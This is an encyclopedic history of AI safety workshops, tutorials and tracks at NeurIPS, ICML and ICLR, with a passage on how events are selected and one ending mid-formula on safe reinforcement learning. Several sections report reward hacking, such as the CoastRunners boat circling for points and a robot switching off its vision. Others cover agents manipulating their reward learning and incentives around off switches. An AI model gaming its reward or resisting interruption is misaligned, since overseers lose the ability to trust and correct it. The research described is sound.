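# AI safety workshops, tutorials, competitions and tracks at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2014–2026

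## How workshops, tutorials, competitions and tracks work at machine learning conferences

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, publish much of their work at conferences rather than in journals. The three largest general conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Since the mid-2010s, all three have hosted a growing number of events on AI safety, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, from everyday failures to catastrophe. These include one-day workshops run by outside researchers, tutorials, competitions, invited talks and tracks, which are whole categories of paper. How much each can contribute to AI safety depends a good deal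 on who selects it and what its organizers and contributors get in return.

The conferences have become very large. NeurIPS, which began in 1987, drew 2,581 people in 2014 and about 26,400 in 2025. The figures below are for the latest completed editions and come from fact sheets by NeurIPS (2025), ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026). Participant counts include online attendees, and ICML took its count on opening day.

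| Edition | Participants | Papers submitted | Papers accepted | Workshops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, San Diego and Mexico City | about 26,400 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 63 |
| ICML 2026, Seoul | 22,789 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 44 |
| ICLR 2026, Rio de Janeiro | 9,954 | 19,525 | 5,357 | 40 |

### The types of event

The main track is a conference's principal peer-reviewed programme, and its papers appear in the proceedings. At NeurIPS, an author submits an anonymized paper of up to nine pages. Anonymous reviewers assess it, and an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. *Refining the Review Cycle* (NeurIPS, 2026) tells area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program". Programme chairs oversee the area chairs. The NeurIPS board appointed Finale Doshi-Velez as senior programme chair for 2026, and she assembled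 the rest of the programme chair team (NeurIPS, 2026). Each of the three conferences accepts roughly one paper in four. At NeurIPS 2026, acceptance guarantees the presenting author a place at the conference.

NeurIPS also runs specialist tracks, each with its own call for papers. The Evaluations & Datasets track, which NeurIPS (2026) renamed from Datasets & Benchmarks, accepts papers on how to measure AI systems. The position paper track accepts arguments about what the field should do. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) requires authors to pick one track and does not allow them to switch later. Evaluations & Datasets papers appear in the same proceedings as main track papers.

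Tutorials are lessons that the tutorial chairs choose from written proposals. NeurIPS's *Call for Tutorials 2026* (2026) allows up to three speakers and two and a half hours. The subject must be fairly mature, and speakers must give a balanced overview rather than promote their own results. The chairs expected to host at most 10 to 14 tutorials in Sydney, the main site, and three to five each in Paris and Atlanta. The audience is broad and includes doctoral students from other specialities, so a tutorial is one of the best chances a conference offers to introduce a subject to newcomers.

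Competition organizers set a task, provide a way to score entries and give teams some months to work on it. At NeurIPS, organizers submit a proposal of up to eight pages to a programme committee, which assesses the scientific question, the fairness of the scoring and the quality of any data. The committee sent out its decisions in June 2026, and NeurIPS (2026) later listed 16 accepted competitions. The organizers of each one get a conference session to present the results. They can then write up what they learned for the next year's Evaluations & Datasets track, which doesn't promise acceptance, or for a dedicated volume, which guarantees acceptance after a light review (NeurIPS, 2026).

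Conference organizers choose the speakers for invited talks directly instead of taking applications. NeurIPS 2025, ICML 2026 and ICLR 2026 each had only six of these talks, so the choice of speakers is some evidence of what the organizers think the whole field should hear.

Workshops are much easier to get. A workshop is a one-day event attached to the conference, with its own call for papers. Outside organizers propose and run it, and they choose the subject, speakers and papers. They also get some free registrations, which can be valuable when a conference sells out. In-person places at ICML 2026 sold out, but ICML (2026) had reserved some for authors and workshop organizers.

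### One proposal's path through NeurIPS

*Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by the conference's six workshop chairs (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026), sets out what researchers had to do to hold a workshop there, such as one on AI safety.

The proposal was due by 6 June and could be at most three pages long, plus at most two pages on the organizers. Reviewers did not have to read anything more. The three pages covered the topic, the invited speakers and which of them had agreed, the expected attendance, a ranking of the three host cities, how the event differed from similar recent ones, and a slogan of up to 140 characters. The pages on organizers described each person's expertise and experience of running events. They also named a programme committee, which was meant to be large enough for every paper to get three reviews without anyone reviewing more than three papers.

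The chairs then passed the proposals to reviewers. They invited 1,021 people, mostly from earlier years' lists of top reviewers, and recruited 353, NeurIPS (2026) reports. At least two reviewers read each proposal and judged its originality, likely impact, speakers, organizing team and logistics. No chair or reviewer may influence the decision on a workshop if one of its organizers works for the same institution. For a large company, this rule covers all employees worldwide.

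The chairs decide by consensus and say they "will not simply add up scores", so a well-reviewed workshop proposal can still be rejected. They also try to balance research areas, and they can accept only as many workshops as each city has rooms for. They accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, a much larger pool than the year before.

Organizers of accepted workshops advertise their own calls for papers. The chairs suggested a submission deadline of 29 August and required organizers to notify authors of decisions by 29 September. A workshop that misses the notification deadline loses its free tickets, and the chairs may cancel it if the organizers stop responding. AI-Native Academia (2026), a workshop on authorship and peer review in the age of AI, used both dates and invited papers of up to four or up to nine pages.

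A NeurIPS 2026 workshop runs for seven to nine hours on a day planned for 11 to 13 December, depending on the city. A typical programme mixes invited talks with short talks by authors, posters and a panel. The chairs want plenty of time for discussion and complain that some past proposals listed a dozen or more invited speakers. NeurIPS provides a room, microphones, poster boards, live streaming and five full registrations (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops*). It does not pay for travel, so organizers need outside money to fly speakers in.

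### Rules that shape what a workshop can be

Organizers may not give talks at their own workshop. They may only introduce the day briefly or moderate a panel. For 2026 the NeurIPS chairs also barred organizers, and anyone with a close personal tie to them, such as a doctoral student, from submitting papers to the workshop. A research group therefore can't simply present its own results, though it can still fill the programme with people who agree with it.

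The chairs also want unfinished work. Papers in the main NeurIPS programme should not be presented at a workshop, even in an invited talk. ICLR's rule is a little looser. In *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, Araujo, Dieng and colleagues (2025) ask only that workshops not "primarily" be a venue for published work.

At NeurIPS, being part of a series "neither helps nor hinders" a workshop proposal, so even a well-attended safety workshop must make its case again the next year. Organizers of a returning workshop must report how many papers and attendees it drew last time, and the team should include people who have not organized it before. Zamzmi and colleagues list "leaning too heavily on past success" among the common mistakes.

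Since 2026, a NeurIPS workshop can have at most eight organizers, and nobody can be listed on more than two proposals. ICLR 2026 set the same two limits. A year earlier, in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025*, Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou (2025) had only asked why a workshop would need more than five or six organizers. The cap on proposals matters for a small field like AI safety because it stops a few well-connected people from organizing many related workshops at a single conference.

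ICML 2026 had the same limit of eight organizers but chose its workshops differently. Its two workshop chairs made every decision without outside reviewers. Neu and Paquette (2026) write in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that one of the two read each of the 247 proposals and rejected any with a clear shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers or vague roles for the organizers. They then grouped the remaining 70 or so by topic, reread them all and debated them over several video calls until 44 remained. They say some of the last cuts reflected "our personal taste as scientists". At least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" (systems that act on their own over many steps) in the title, and only a handful of them were accepted.

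ICML also prefers novelty more openly than NeurIPS does. In its call for workshops, ICML tells proposers that a first or perhaps second edition stands a better chance than a long-running series. It gives "AI Safety" as an example of a topic too broad to stand out, and suggests something more like "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts". (A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.) Organizers thus have a reason to keep the word "safety" out of their titles, so a count of titles that contain it will miss some relevant workshops.

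ICLR 2026 used a method closer to that of NeurIPS. According to ICLR (2026), 74 reviewers wrote 417 reviews, at least three for each proposal, and the chairs accepted 40 of 135 valid proposals. The chairs also tried to avoid repeating topics, speakers and organizers across workshops. At all three conferences, an increase of one or two safety workshops from one year to the next may reflect the chairs' preferences or the number of rooms rather than a change in the field, especially at ICML, where two people chose the workshops according to their own preferences.

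### Non-archival papers

All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, meaning that authors present them but the conference does not formally publish them. Organizers can choose whether to post them online.

Non-archival workshops attract authors because they can still publish the same work elsewhere. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) treats any other archival submission by the same authors as prior work, and may reject two papers if one makes the other too small an advance. Non-archival workshop papers are exempt. Reviewers who recognize a submission from a workshop must not reject it for having appeared there, and must not mention the workshop in their review, since that could reveal who the authors are. A researcher can therefore show an early result, hear objections and meet people who work on similar problems, and still submit the work to the main track.

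Authors can submit the same work to the main track and a workshop at the same time. Main-track papers for NeurIPS 2026 were due on 6 May, with decisions on 24 September. The suggested workshop deadline fell between those dates, and workshops had to notify authors by 29 September. The NeuroAI Workshop (2024) encouraged authors to send in short versions of papers they had submitted to the main conference. Under current guidance, a paper accepted to the main track should not also appear in a workshop, but workshop organizers have only five days between the main-track decisions and their own notification deadline to find out which papers were accepted.

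Workshops can also accept work too minor for the main track. ICLR encourages each of its workshops to take very short papers, such as a modest theoretical result or a re-analysis of someone else's experiment. Araujo and colleagues say this is partly to reach authors "outside the ML conference publication circuit", a group that probably includes many people who are new to AI safety.

### Bridges and enclaves

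A safety event at one of these conferences is a bridge if it moves people, ideas or papers between the safety community and mainstream machine learning. It is an enclave if the people who organize it, attend it and read its papers mostly belong to the safety community already. The NeurIPS chairs describe workshops as a way to "bring together people with common interests to form communities". An enclave may do that very well, but it does little to change what everyone else at the conference works on.

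NeurIPS workshops can be different kinds of events, and four features that outsiders can at least partly observe help distinguish them.

It is easiest to check whether the organizers include both people from safety organizations and people who made their names in other areas of machine learning, because workshops publish short lists of their organizers. These lists can mislead, since all three conferences favour diverse teams, which gives proposers an incentive to add a well-known outsider who then does little of the work. ICML discourages "advisory panels" whose members are only marginally involved, presumably because some workshops have had them.

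Mixed speakers and a mixed audience are better evidence, because they show who was in the room. Programmes list the speakers, but audiences are much harder to study. Returning workshops have to tell NeurIPS how many people came last time, but a head count does not distinguish safety researchers from people who dropped in out of curiosity.

Another measure is how many workshop papers later reach a main track or a journal. This number is firm but easy to over-interpret. Some authors will have submitted to the main track months before they sent anything to the workshop, so those acceptances can hardly be credited to the workshop. The number also needs a baseline, such as the main tracks' one-in-four acceptance rate or the record of workshops on other subjects.

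Finally, safety topics may enter the programme that the conference itself controls, and there are signs of this in 2026. After an open call for nominations, ICML restricted its tutorials to six topics, including "Safety, Machine Unlearning, Watermarking, and Fingerprinting". (Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.) ICML (2026) also listed "AI safety and ethics" among the fields of its six invited speakers. But the NeurIPS call for main-track papers lists 21 subject areas, and neither safety nor alignment (the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue what people intend) is among them. The nearest is "Socio-technical aspects of AI". The list is not exhaustive, so it doesn't exclude safety papers. Workshops may not be the reason safety has entered the official programme where it has. Companies now sell language models to a great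 many people, and their researchers would probably want tutorials on safety even without any workshops on it.

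## The first safety events, 2014–2017

In 2014 an argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, spread from philosophy into the newspapers. Google bought the AI company DeepMind for a rumoured £400 million, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how such a system might escape human control. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and read the book, warned that with AI "we are summoning the demon". This seemed ridiculous to many of the people building AI systems, who were still trying to get programs to recognize speech and objects.

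At the banquet after NIPS 2014, a few researchers discussed how the publicity might affect their work. One of them was Neil Lawrence, who had chaired the conference's workshops and symposia in 2011. They had different views on which problems mattered most, and Lawrence was more concerned with data and privacy than with superintelligence. But they all thought the field should join the debate, because if the people who developed the new methods stayed out of it, others would speak for them. Their motive was therefore at least partly defensive and didn't depend on a belief in superintelligence.

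The 2015 committee revived the symposium, a longer session on a subject of wide interest, partly to allow thorough discussion of big topics such as deep learning without letting them take over the conference. Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan proposed a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society, and the committee chose it as one of three.

### Algorithms Among Us

The symposium ran from 3 pm to 9 pm on 10 December 2015 in Montreal. Its organizers gave much the same reason for it as the banquet guests had. They wrote in the programme, *Algorithms Among Us*, kept by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, that machine learning researchers had to take part in the public debate or risk becoming its victims, as genetic engineering had.

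The first of the three panels covered near-term issues and followed talks by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the legal scholar Ian Kerr. Its members included the privacy researcher Cynthia Dwork, Lawrence, and Finale Doshi-Velez, now the senior programme chair of NeurIPS 2026. The second panel, moderated by Shanahan, discussed whether, when and how anyone would build human-level AI. Its members were Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng of Baidu, Shane Legg of DeepMind, the psychologist Gary Marcus and Tom Dietterich, a machine learning professor. After dinner, Bostrom spoke, and Percy Liang of Stanford gave a talk on how hard it is to specify what an AI system should do. The last panel then discussed which research would be worth starting at once if human-level AI was eventually coming.

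Two people from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, wrote the fullest accounts of the day. The institute had helped to organize it, so they were not neutral, but both reported the sceptics' views at some length.

Ng, one of the sceptics, had already compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and in Montreal he changed the comparison to Alpha Centauri. According to Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, he argued that even the best forecasters can't predict anything five years ahead, so predictions over longer periods are useless. Shanahan replied that if we know nothing about the world beyond five years, we can't rule out general AI in twenty. His reply seems right, because total uncertainty is no better a basis for saying that AI is far off than for saying that it is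 near. But it doesn't follow that anyone in 2015 could do useful research on the problem, which was the subject of the evening panel.

LeCun doubted that "human-level intelligence" meant anything definite, and he compared progress in AI to crossing mountains in fog, with some peaks visible and an unknown number hidden. He also saw no reason to give machines an instinct for self-preservation, and he did not expect AI without such drives to behave as badly as people do.

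Legg thought AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized": the dangers were not imminent, as the media suggested, but the research problems deserved far more work. He named four:

- goal-system stability, or whether a system keeps the goals it started with as it changes;
- interruptibility, or whether people can stop it;
- containment, or running it where it can't affect the outside world;
- turning thought experiments like those in Bostrom's book into formal problems.

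This was perhaps the most practical contribution of the day, since other researchers could pick an item and start. Work on interruptibility advanced quickly. By the following summer, the paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* had formalized what it means to give an agent an incentive to obey a shutdown signal, though it appeared at UAI, another AI conference. *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) lists it among the year's work on long-term safety.

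The panellists also argued over interpretability (methods for understanding why a model gives the outputs it does), and their disagreement did not simply follow the split between those worried about long-term risks and the sceptics. LeCun thought the main benefit of an interpretable system was robustness, meaning that it keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs. He expected better transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned on one task for another, to provide that anyway, without making the system less effective. Liang answered that people outside the field needed explanations of what these systems were doing, which robustness alone can't provide. LeCun added that even decision trees, which researchers usually consider transparent, aren't necessarily so. Dwork said they needed a clearer definition before they could conclude anything.

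The panellists agreed more about jobs. Almost every speaker expected AI to hurt the job market, and Ng called unemployment the biggest challenge. Conn (2015) concludes in *The AI Wars* that the panellists disagreed mostly about when to start work on safety, not whether to. That is probably a little generous, because Ng said he was glad that other people studied the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it.

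Still, Bostrom and Legg shared a stage at the symposium with some of the best-known people in machine learning, at a conference with almost 4,000 attendees, so it was a bridge by most of the tests in the previous section. But it was a day of talks and panels, and researchers could not present technical work on the problems there, which a workshop with a call for papers would allow.

### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

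Dietterich, Liang and Weller had all taken part in the symposium. Six months later they were among the organizers of *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, a workshop at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford was listed first among the organizers. The workshop ran again at NIPS in Barcelona that December and at ICML in Sydney in August 2017.

The organizers described each workshop in the conference listing and at greater length in a call for papers. The listings for the three editions are in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* and ICML's page for the 2017 edition.

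| Edition | Themes in the conference listing | Further headings in the call for papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2016 | robustness, adaptation, monitoring | none |
| NIPS 2016 | robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring | value learning |
| ICML 2017 | robustness, awareness, adaptation | monitoring, value alignment, reward hacking, human factors |

Four of these themes recur, and the talks at the NIPS edition illustrate most of them.

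Yishay Mansour gave a talk on robustness that treated prediction as a zero-sum game between an adversary, who corrupts the input, and a predictor, who tries to give the right answer anyway. The adversary picks a corruption rule from a fixed list, as a spammer might pick from a few ways of misspelling a word. In one version it must choose the rule in advance, and in a harder one it sees the original input first. Mansour and his collaborators found efficient, near-optimal strategies for both. They also studied a learner that trains on clean data and then receives corrupted data, where a near-optimal strategy is to choose the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the corrupted inputs. The abstract is in the NIPS (2016) workshop book.

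Awareness means that a system can detect when its predictions have stopped being reliable. A self-driving car trained only on clear roads should detect that snow is unlike anything in its training data, and slow down or call for help. This depends on calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A badly calibrated model may report the same confidence in snow as on clear roads.

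Adaptation also requires the system to keep working after the change. Anqi Liu spoke about covariate shift, a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. A diagnostic program trained mostly on young patients faces this problem when it is used on old ones, if the same symptoms still indicate the same diseases.

Monitoring relies on people's judgement, and they need tools to check whether a large system is still performing well and to find the fault if it isn't. At NIPS, D. Sculley presented a rubric for scoring how well engineers test a machine learning system in production, and later a debugger for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software.

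The organizers rarely mentioned the far future. In the first call, Steinhardt (2016) named autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants as the applications at stake, and referred to the long term only in saying that AI systems should be "robust and beneficial in the long run". In the call for the NIPS edition, Steinhardt (2016) wrote of strengthening "reliability engineering for machine learning systems". He also asked how to deploy autonomous systems safely on a scale where human monitoring becomes "difficult or infeasible", and how an agent should act in "radically new contexts". An engineer at a car company could apply these questions to next year's product, and someone who had read Bostrom could apply them to machines that nobody can supervise.

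The organizers could have used the word "alignment". Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, who helped organize the first edition, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI. That same year, they and their colleagues surveyed the open technical problems of "AI alignment" (Taylor et al., 2016). The workshop's language did not necessarily disguise its purpose, since robustness and monitoring are real problems for surgical robots. Value learning appears in the NIPS call but not in the conference listing, perhaps only because the organizers wrote the listing earlier.

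The theme of reliability attracted a mixed programme. Of the seven half-hour talks at the NIPS edition, only Anca Dragan's was plainly about giving machines the right goals, and its title, "Learning Reliable Objectives", also referred to reliability. The others included Ian Goodfellow on adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a model get them wrong), Jennifer Hill on causal inference and Mykel Kochenderfer on collision avoidance for aircraft. A short talk on exploitable bugs in machine learning software was titled "Summoning Demons", presumably a joke at Musk's expense.

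The long-term work was mostly among the papers. CSER, a co-sponsor, counts 29 of them, all "in AI safety", and says that regular workshops like this one embed safety in the wider field. The label is a loose one if it covers the contributed talks, one of which was about online prediction with selfish experts. But Krakovna picked out three that bear on long-term safety, and they give an idea of what the workshop could carry under its modest title:

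- Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that learns what it should be rewarded for while it is already trying to collect the reward. Such an agent can have an incentive to manipulate the learning process, and they discussed ways to weaken it.
- Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell asked whether robots should have off switches, and examined some bad effects of giving a robot an incentive to comply.
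- Zachary Lipton and colleagues worked on agents that repeat catastrophic mistakes. As an agent learns to avoid a disaster, it meets fewer examples of it, forgets them, and eventually blunders into it again. Their remedy, "intrinsic fear", is a second model that estimates how likely each situation is to lead to catastrophe within a certain number of steps.

Such work also appeared in the main track in 2016. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Dragan presented a method for a person to teach a robot what they want through demonstrations designed to instruct. Another paper dealt with exploring an unknown environment without getting into situations that can't be undone. Main-track reviewers were evidently willing to accept safety papers, at least when they were about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

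### Concrete problems

Amodei, Olah and four colleagues, including Steinhardt, published the best-known statement of the same approach, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in the month of the first workshop. They wrote about "accidents", which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They explained their choice of vocabulary, which the workshop's organizers had not done in their calls. Much of the public discussion had focused on superintelligent agents, and they thought this was unnecessary and likely to produce speculation that "lack[s] precision". They argued that it was usually more productive to start from practical problems with current methods, which they expected to matter more as systems improved.

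"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and groups them by what goes wrong. In two cases the designer has chosen a faulty objective. The robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect), or switch off its vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). In the third, the designer could judge the robot's behaviour correctly, but it isn't practical to do so often. The robot can't ask the staff about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from limited supervision. In the last two, the objective is right but the learning goes wrong. The robot might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or apply habits from the office on a factory floor.

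"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" not only lists problems but also suggests possible solutions and shows where they fail. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalize the robot in proportion to *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the current state of the world *s*ᵢ and the starting state *s*₀. But then the robot would also resist changes made by other people or by nature. A better penalty would compare the future the robot is bringing about with the future if it did nothing. That fails when doing nothing is itself dangerous, as when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

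The paper puts much more weight on objectives than the first ICML call did. Three of its five problems concern them, whereas Steinhardt's call mentioned them only in passing, in a phrase about an agent's uncertainty over its loss function, the quantity it is trying to minimize. The workshops then gave objectives more attention too. The *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* (2017) had separate headings for value alignment and reward hacking, which the organizers defined as a system getting high reward in a way its designer did not intend.

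### Aligned Artificial Intelligence

*Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, held at NIPS 2017 in Long Beach on 9 December, four months after Sydney, was the first of these events with alignment in its title. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and David Duvenaud, who had all organized the previous NIPS edition, ran it with Dragan and David Krueger. Reliability was now one of three challenges, along with learning rewards that reflect what people want and coping with the limited knowledge and reasoning of both machines and their users.

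*Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, by Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, uses as its central example a reinforcement learning agent that "hacks" its reward function. OpenAI had described such a case a year earlier in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), after training an agent on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Human players understand that the goal is to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

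The designers had given the agent the wrong task, and it had learned that task very well. A better learning algorithm would not have helped, and might only have found the lagoon sooner. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or feedback instead, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. But it also pointed out that a neural network used to supply the reward may have adversarial examples of its own, meaning situations that it scores highly for no sensible reason.

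In his workshop talk, *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, Goodfellow (2017) argued that anyone who wants to use alignment to guarantee safety probably has to solve adversarial robustness first. Suppose an agent has a learned model of what people like and looks for whatever the model rates highest. That search acts like a deliberate attack on the model, so the agent is likely to end up exploiting the model's errors. Many proposals have the agent act cautiously when its confidence is low, and Goodfellow cited one by Hadfield-Menell, his host. But the agent can't rely on low confidence to reveal these errors, because models are often more confident about adversarial examples than about ordinary inputs that they classify correctly.

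Goodfellow was not convinced that alignment was the right goal, either. He argued that people have different values, some of them bad, and still manage to cooperate without being fully aligned. He thought a simpler principle, such as keeping an agent's impact low or its actions reversible, might be easier to get right than a model of human preferences. He also said that machine learning researchers had been working on alignment for decades, since recognizing objects in pictures amounts to learning how people prefer to categorize them. That definition is broad enough to cover nearly all of supervised learning, but it was a friendly way to include other researchers in the discussion.

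Most of the other talks were about objectives, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' schedule. Satinder Singh discussed how an agent should choose which questions to ask people about side effects. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compared alignment with incomplete contracts, which can't cover every possible situation. Paul Christiano spoke on learning from human feedback, Owain Evans on predicting the judgements people reach after deliberation, and Leike on learning reward functions. In a short talk, Hadrien Hendrikx extended safe interruptibility, which had been on Legg's list two years earlier, to several agents learning at once. The day ended with an informal discussion of open problems.

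Five of the six half-hour talks were about what goals machines should have, compared with one of seven at the previous year's NIPS edition, and this time no aircraft engineer spoke. The new title may have narrowed the workshop's range, though the organizers presumably chose the title and speakers together, and Singh and Goodfellow were both machine learning researchers.

The main conference track that week also included a talk on the topic, *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The paper observes that a designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind, such as driving on clean roads. An agent that later encounters snow should therefore treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as an instruction to drive just as fast.

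## Robustness, uncertainty and safe reinforcement learning, 2018–2021

*Aligned Artificial Intelligence* had been mainly about what goals machines should have, but safety workshops covered that subject much less over the next four years. Most of their papers came from one of three technical programmes: adversarial robustness (making models withstand deliberate attacks), uncertainty (making them recognize when they are likely to be wrong) and safe reinforcement learning (making agents collect reward while keeping harm within a limit). Researchers could work on any of these without caring about superintelligence, and most probably did. At ICLR in 2019, though, the organizers of one workshop aimed to bring them together with researchers on long-term safety, and one organizer published unusually full figures on the submissions.

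### Adversarial examples and the norm ball

To study adversarial examples mathematically, researchers need a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may do. The usual one in these years let the attacker add any perturbation *δ* to an input *x*, as long as its size stayed within a budget *ε*:

‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

The double bars denote a norm, which measures size. Under the infinity norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number in the input. If the input is a photograph with brightness values from 0 to 255 and *ε* is 8, the attacker may shift every pixel by up to about 3 per cent of the range, which people hardly notice. Other norms limit the total change. For each norm, the permitted inputs form a "ball" around the original, and a model is robust at *x* if it gives the right answer *y* for every input in the ball.

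The standard defence, adversarial training, looks for model parameters *θ* that keep the worst loss in the ball as small as possible on average:

minimize over *θ*: 𝔼 [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

In practice, a program searches for the most damaging perturbation of each training example, adjusts the model to handle it, and repeats this many times. The search can miss the worst case, so a model that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Verification researchers try to prove that no attack inside the ball can succeed, but this is hard for large networks.

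The norm ball made the field easy to enter, because anyone could take a standard set of images, fix *ε* and compare a new defence with the old ones. NIPS had already run a competition on norm-bounded attacks and defences in 2017. But real attackers have no reason to stay inside the ball, since someone who wants a car to misread a road sign can put a sticker on the sign.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

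*Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, the longest-running of the four events discussed here, began in 2018 at UAI, where *Safely Interruptible Agents* had appeared two years earlier. In the UAI (2018) listing, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and three co-organizers wrote that deep networks can be remarkably accurate but sometimes fail, for example because data are scarce, noisy or unlike those in training. Most of the 26 papers listed in the event's *Accepted Papers* were about statistical methods, and only one title mentioned adversarial training. The talks covered a wider range of topics, and the *Schedule* includes Sergey Levine on safety in reinforcement learning and Rich Caruana on why "Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models".

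Calibration was one of the main subjects. It is perfect when, for every *p*, a fraction *p* of the answers given with confidence *p* are right. Suppose a program checks 100 scans for tumours:

| Stated confidence | Scans | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% | none |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the cases. Here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. The program is reliable when it is fairly sure but overconfident when it is very sure. This is worse than the reverse if doctors recheck only the scans the program is less sure about.

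Lakshminarayanan brought the subject to ICML in June 2019 with a workshop called *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*. His co-organizers were Sharon Li, Dan Hendrycks, Justin Gilmer and Tom Dietterich, who had helped organize *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. Kilian Weinberger told the workshop that deep networks are typically badly miscalibrated but that this is easy to fix, according to his abstract in the workshop book by ICML (2019). One standard fix, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's scores by a constant, which lowers its confidence without changing which answer scores highest. A single constant would not fully correct the example, because it would also lower the 70 per cent predictions, which are already right.

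Calibration alone isn't enough, either. The program got 76 scans right, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 76 per cent confidence for every scan, but doctors wouldn't know which ones to recheck. Weinberger also described a conflict between calibration and fairness. A calibrated classifier can equalize only one kind of error, such as missed diagnoses, across groups of people, and even then it does no better than an existing classifier with some of its predictions replaced at random.

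The other main subject was unfamiliar inputs. In ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* workshop, the organizers gave the example of a handwritten-digit classifier that is shown a picture of a cat. The classifier has to divide its confidence among ten digits, and it may assign nearly all of it to one. The simplest detector flags an input only when the highest confidence falls below a threshold, so it misses unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence.

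Maksym Andriushchenko explained at the workshop that networks made of ReLUs, the most common building block, almost inevitably become highly confident far from their training data. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and is linear in each. As an input moves further from the training data in one direction, the gap between the top score and the others generally keeps growing, and the confidence approaches 100 per cent. He and his collaborators used a method similar to adversarial training to teach networks to give low confidence far from the data, while keeping about the same accuracy on ordinary inputs. David Madras proposed treating an input as unfamiliar if adding it to the training set would change the model's parameters significantly.

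ICML's *Poster Session (click to see links)* lists 140 posters for the workshop's 2020 edition, and the *Accepted Papers* page for 2021 lists 108 papers. Both editions took place online. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein presented AutoAttack, a set of varied attacks that need no tuning. AutoAttack made it harder for researchers to overrate a defence by testing it only with weak attacks.

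Some 2021 papers raised doubts about how much progress the programme had made. Fahim Tajwar and colleagues reported that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs perform inconsistently across datasets, so none is clearly the best. John Miller and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy after a distribution shift. If that holds widely, building more accurate models already does much to improve robustness to natural shifts. The case for a separate programme would then rest on failures that greater accuracy doesn't fix, such as adversarial examples and overconfidence.

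The organizers of ICML's 2021 workshop *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* named self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis as applications and did not mention advanced AI. But they accepted an alignment paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Jack Koch and colleagues, which studied agents that stay competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained on a game where a coin always lies at the end of the level may learn to run to the end, and will then run past the coin if someone moves it. Because this is a failure under distribution shift, Koch and colleagues could present it to an audience that had come to hear about calibration.

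### Safe reinforcement learning

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximizes its expected total reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the designer often adds a cost and sets a limit on it:

maximize 𝔼 [ Σ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ] subject to 𝔼 [ Σ *γ*ᵗ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ] ≤ *d*

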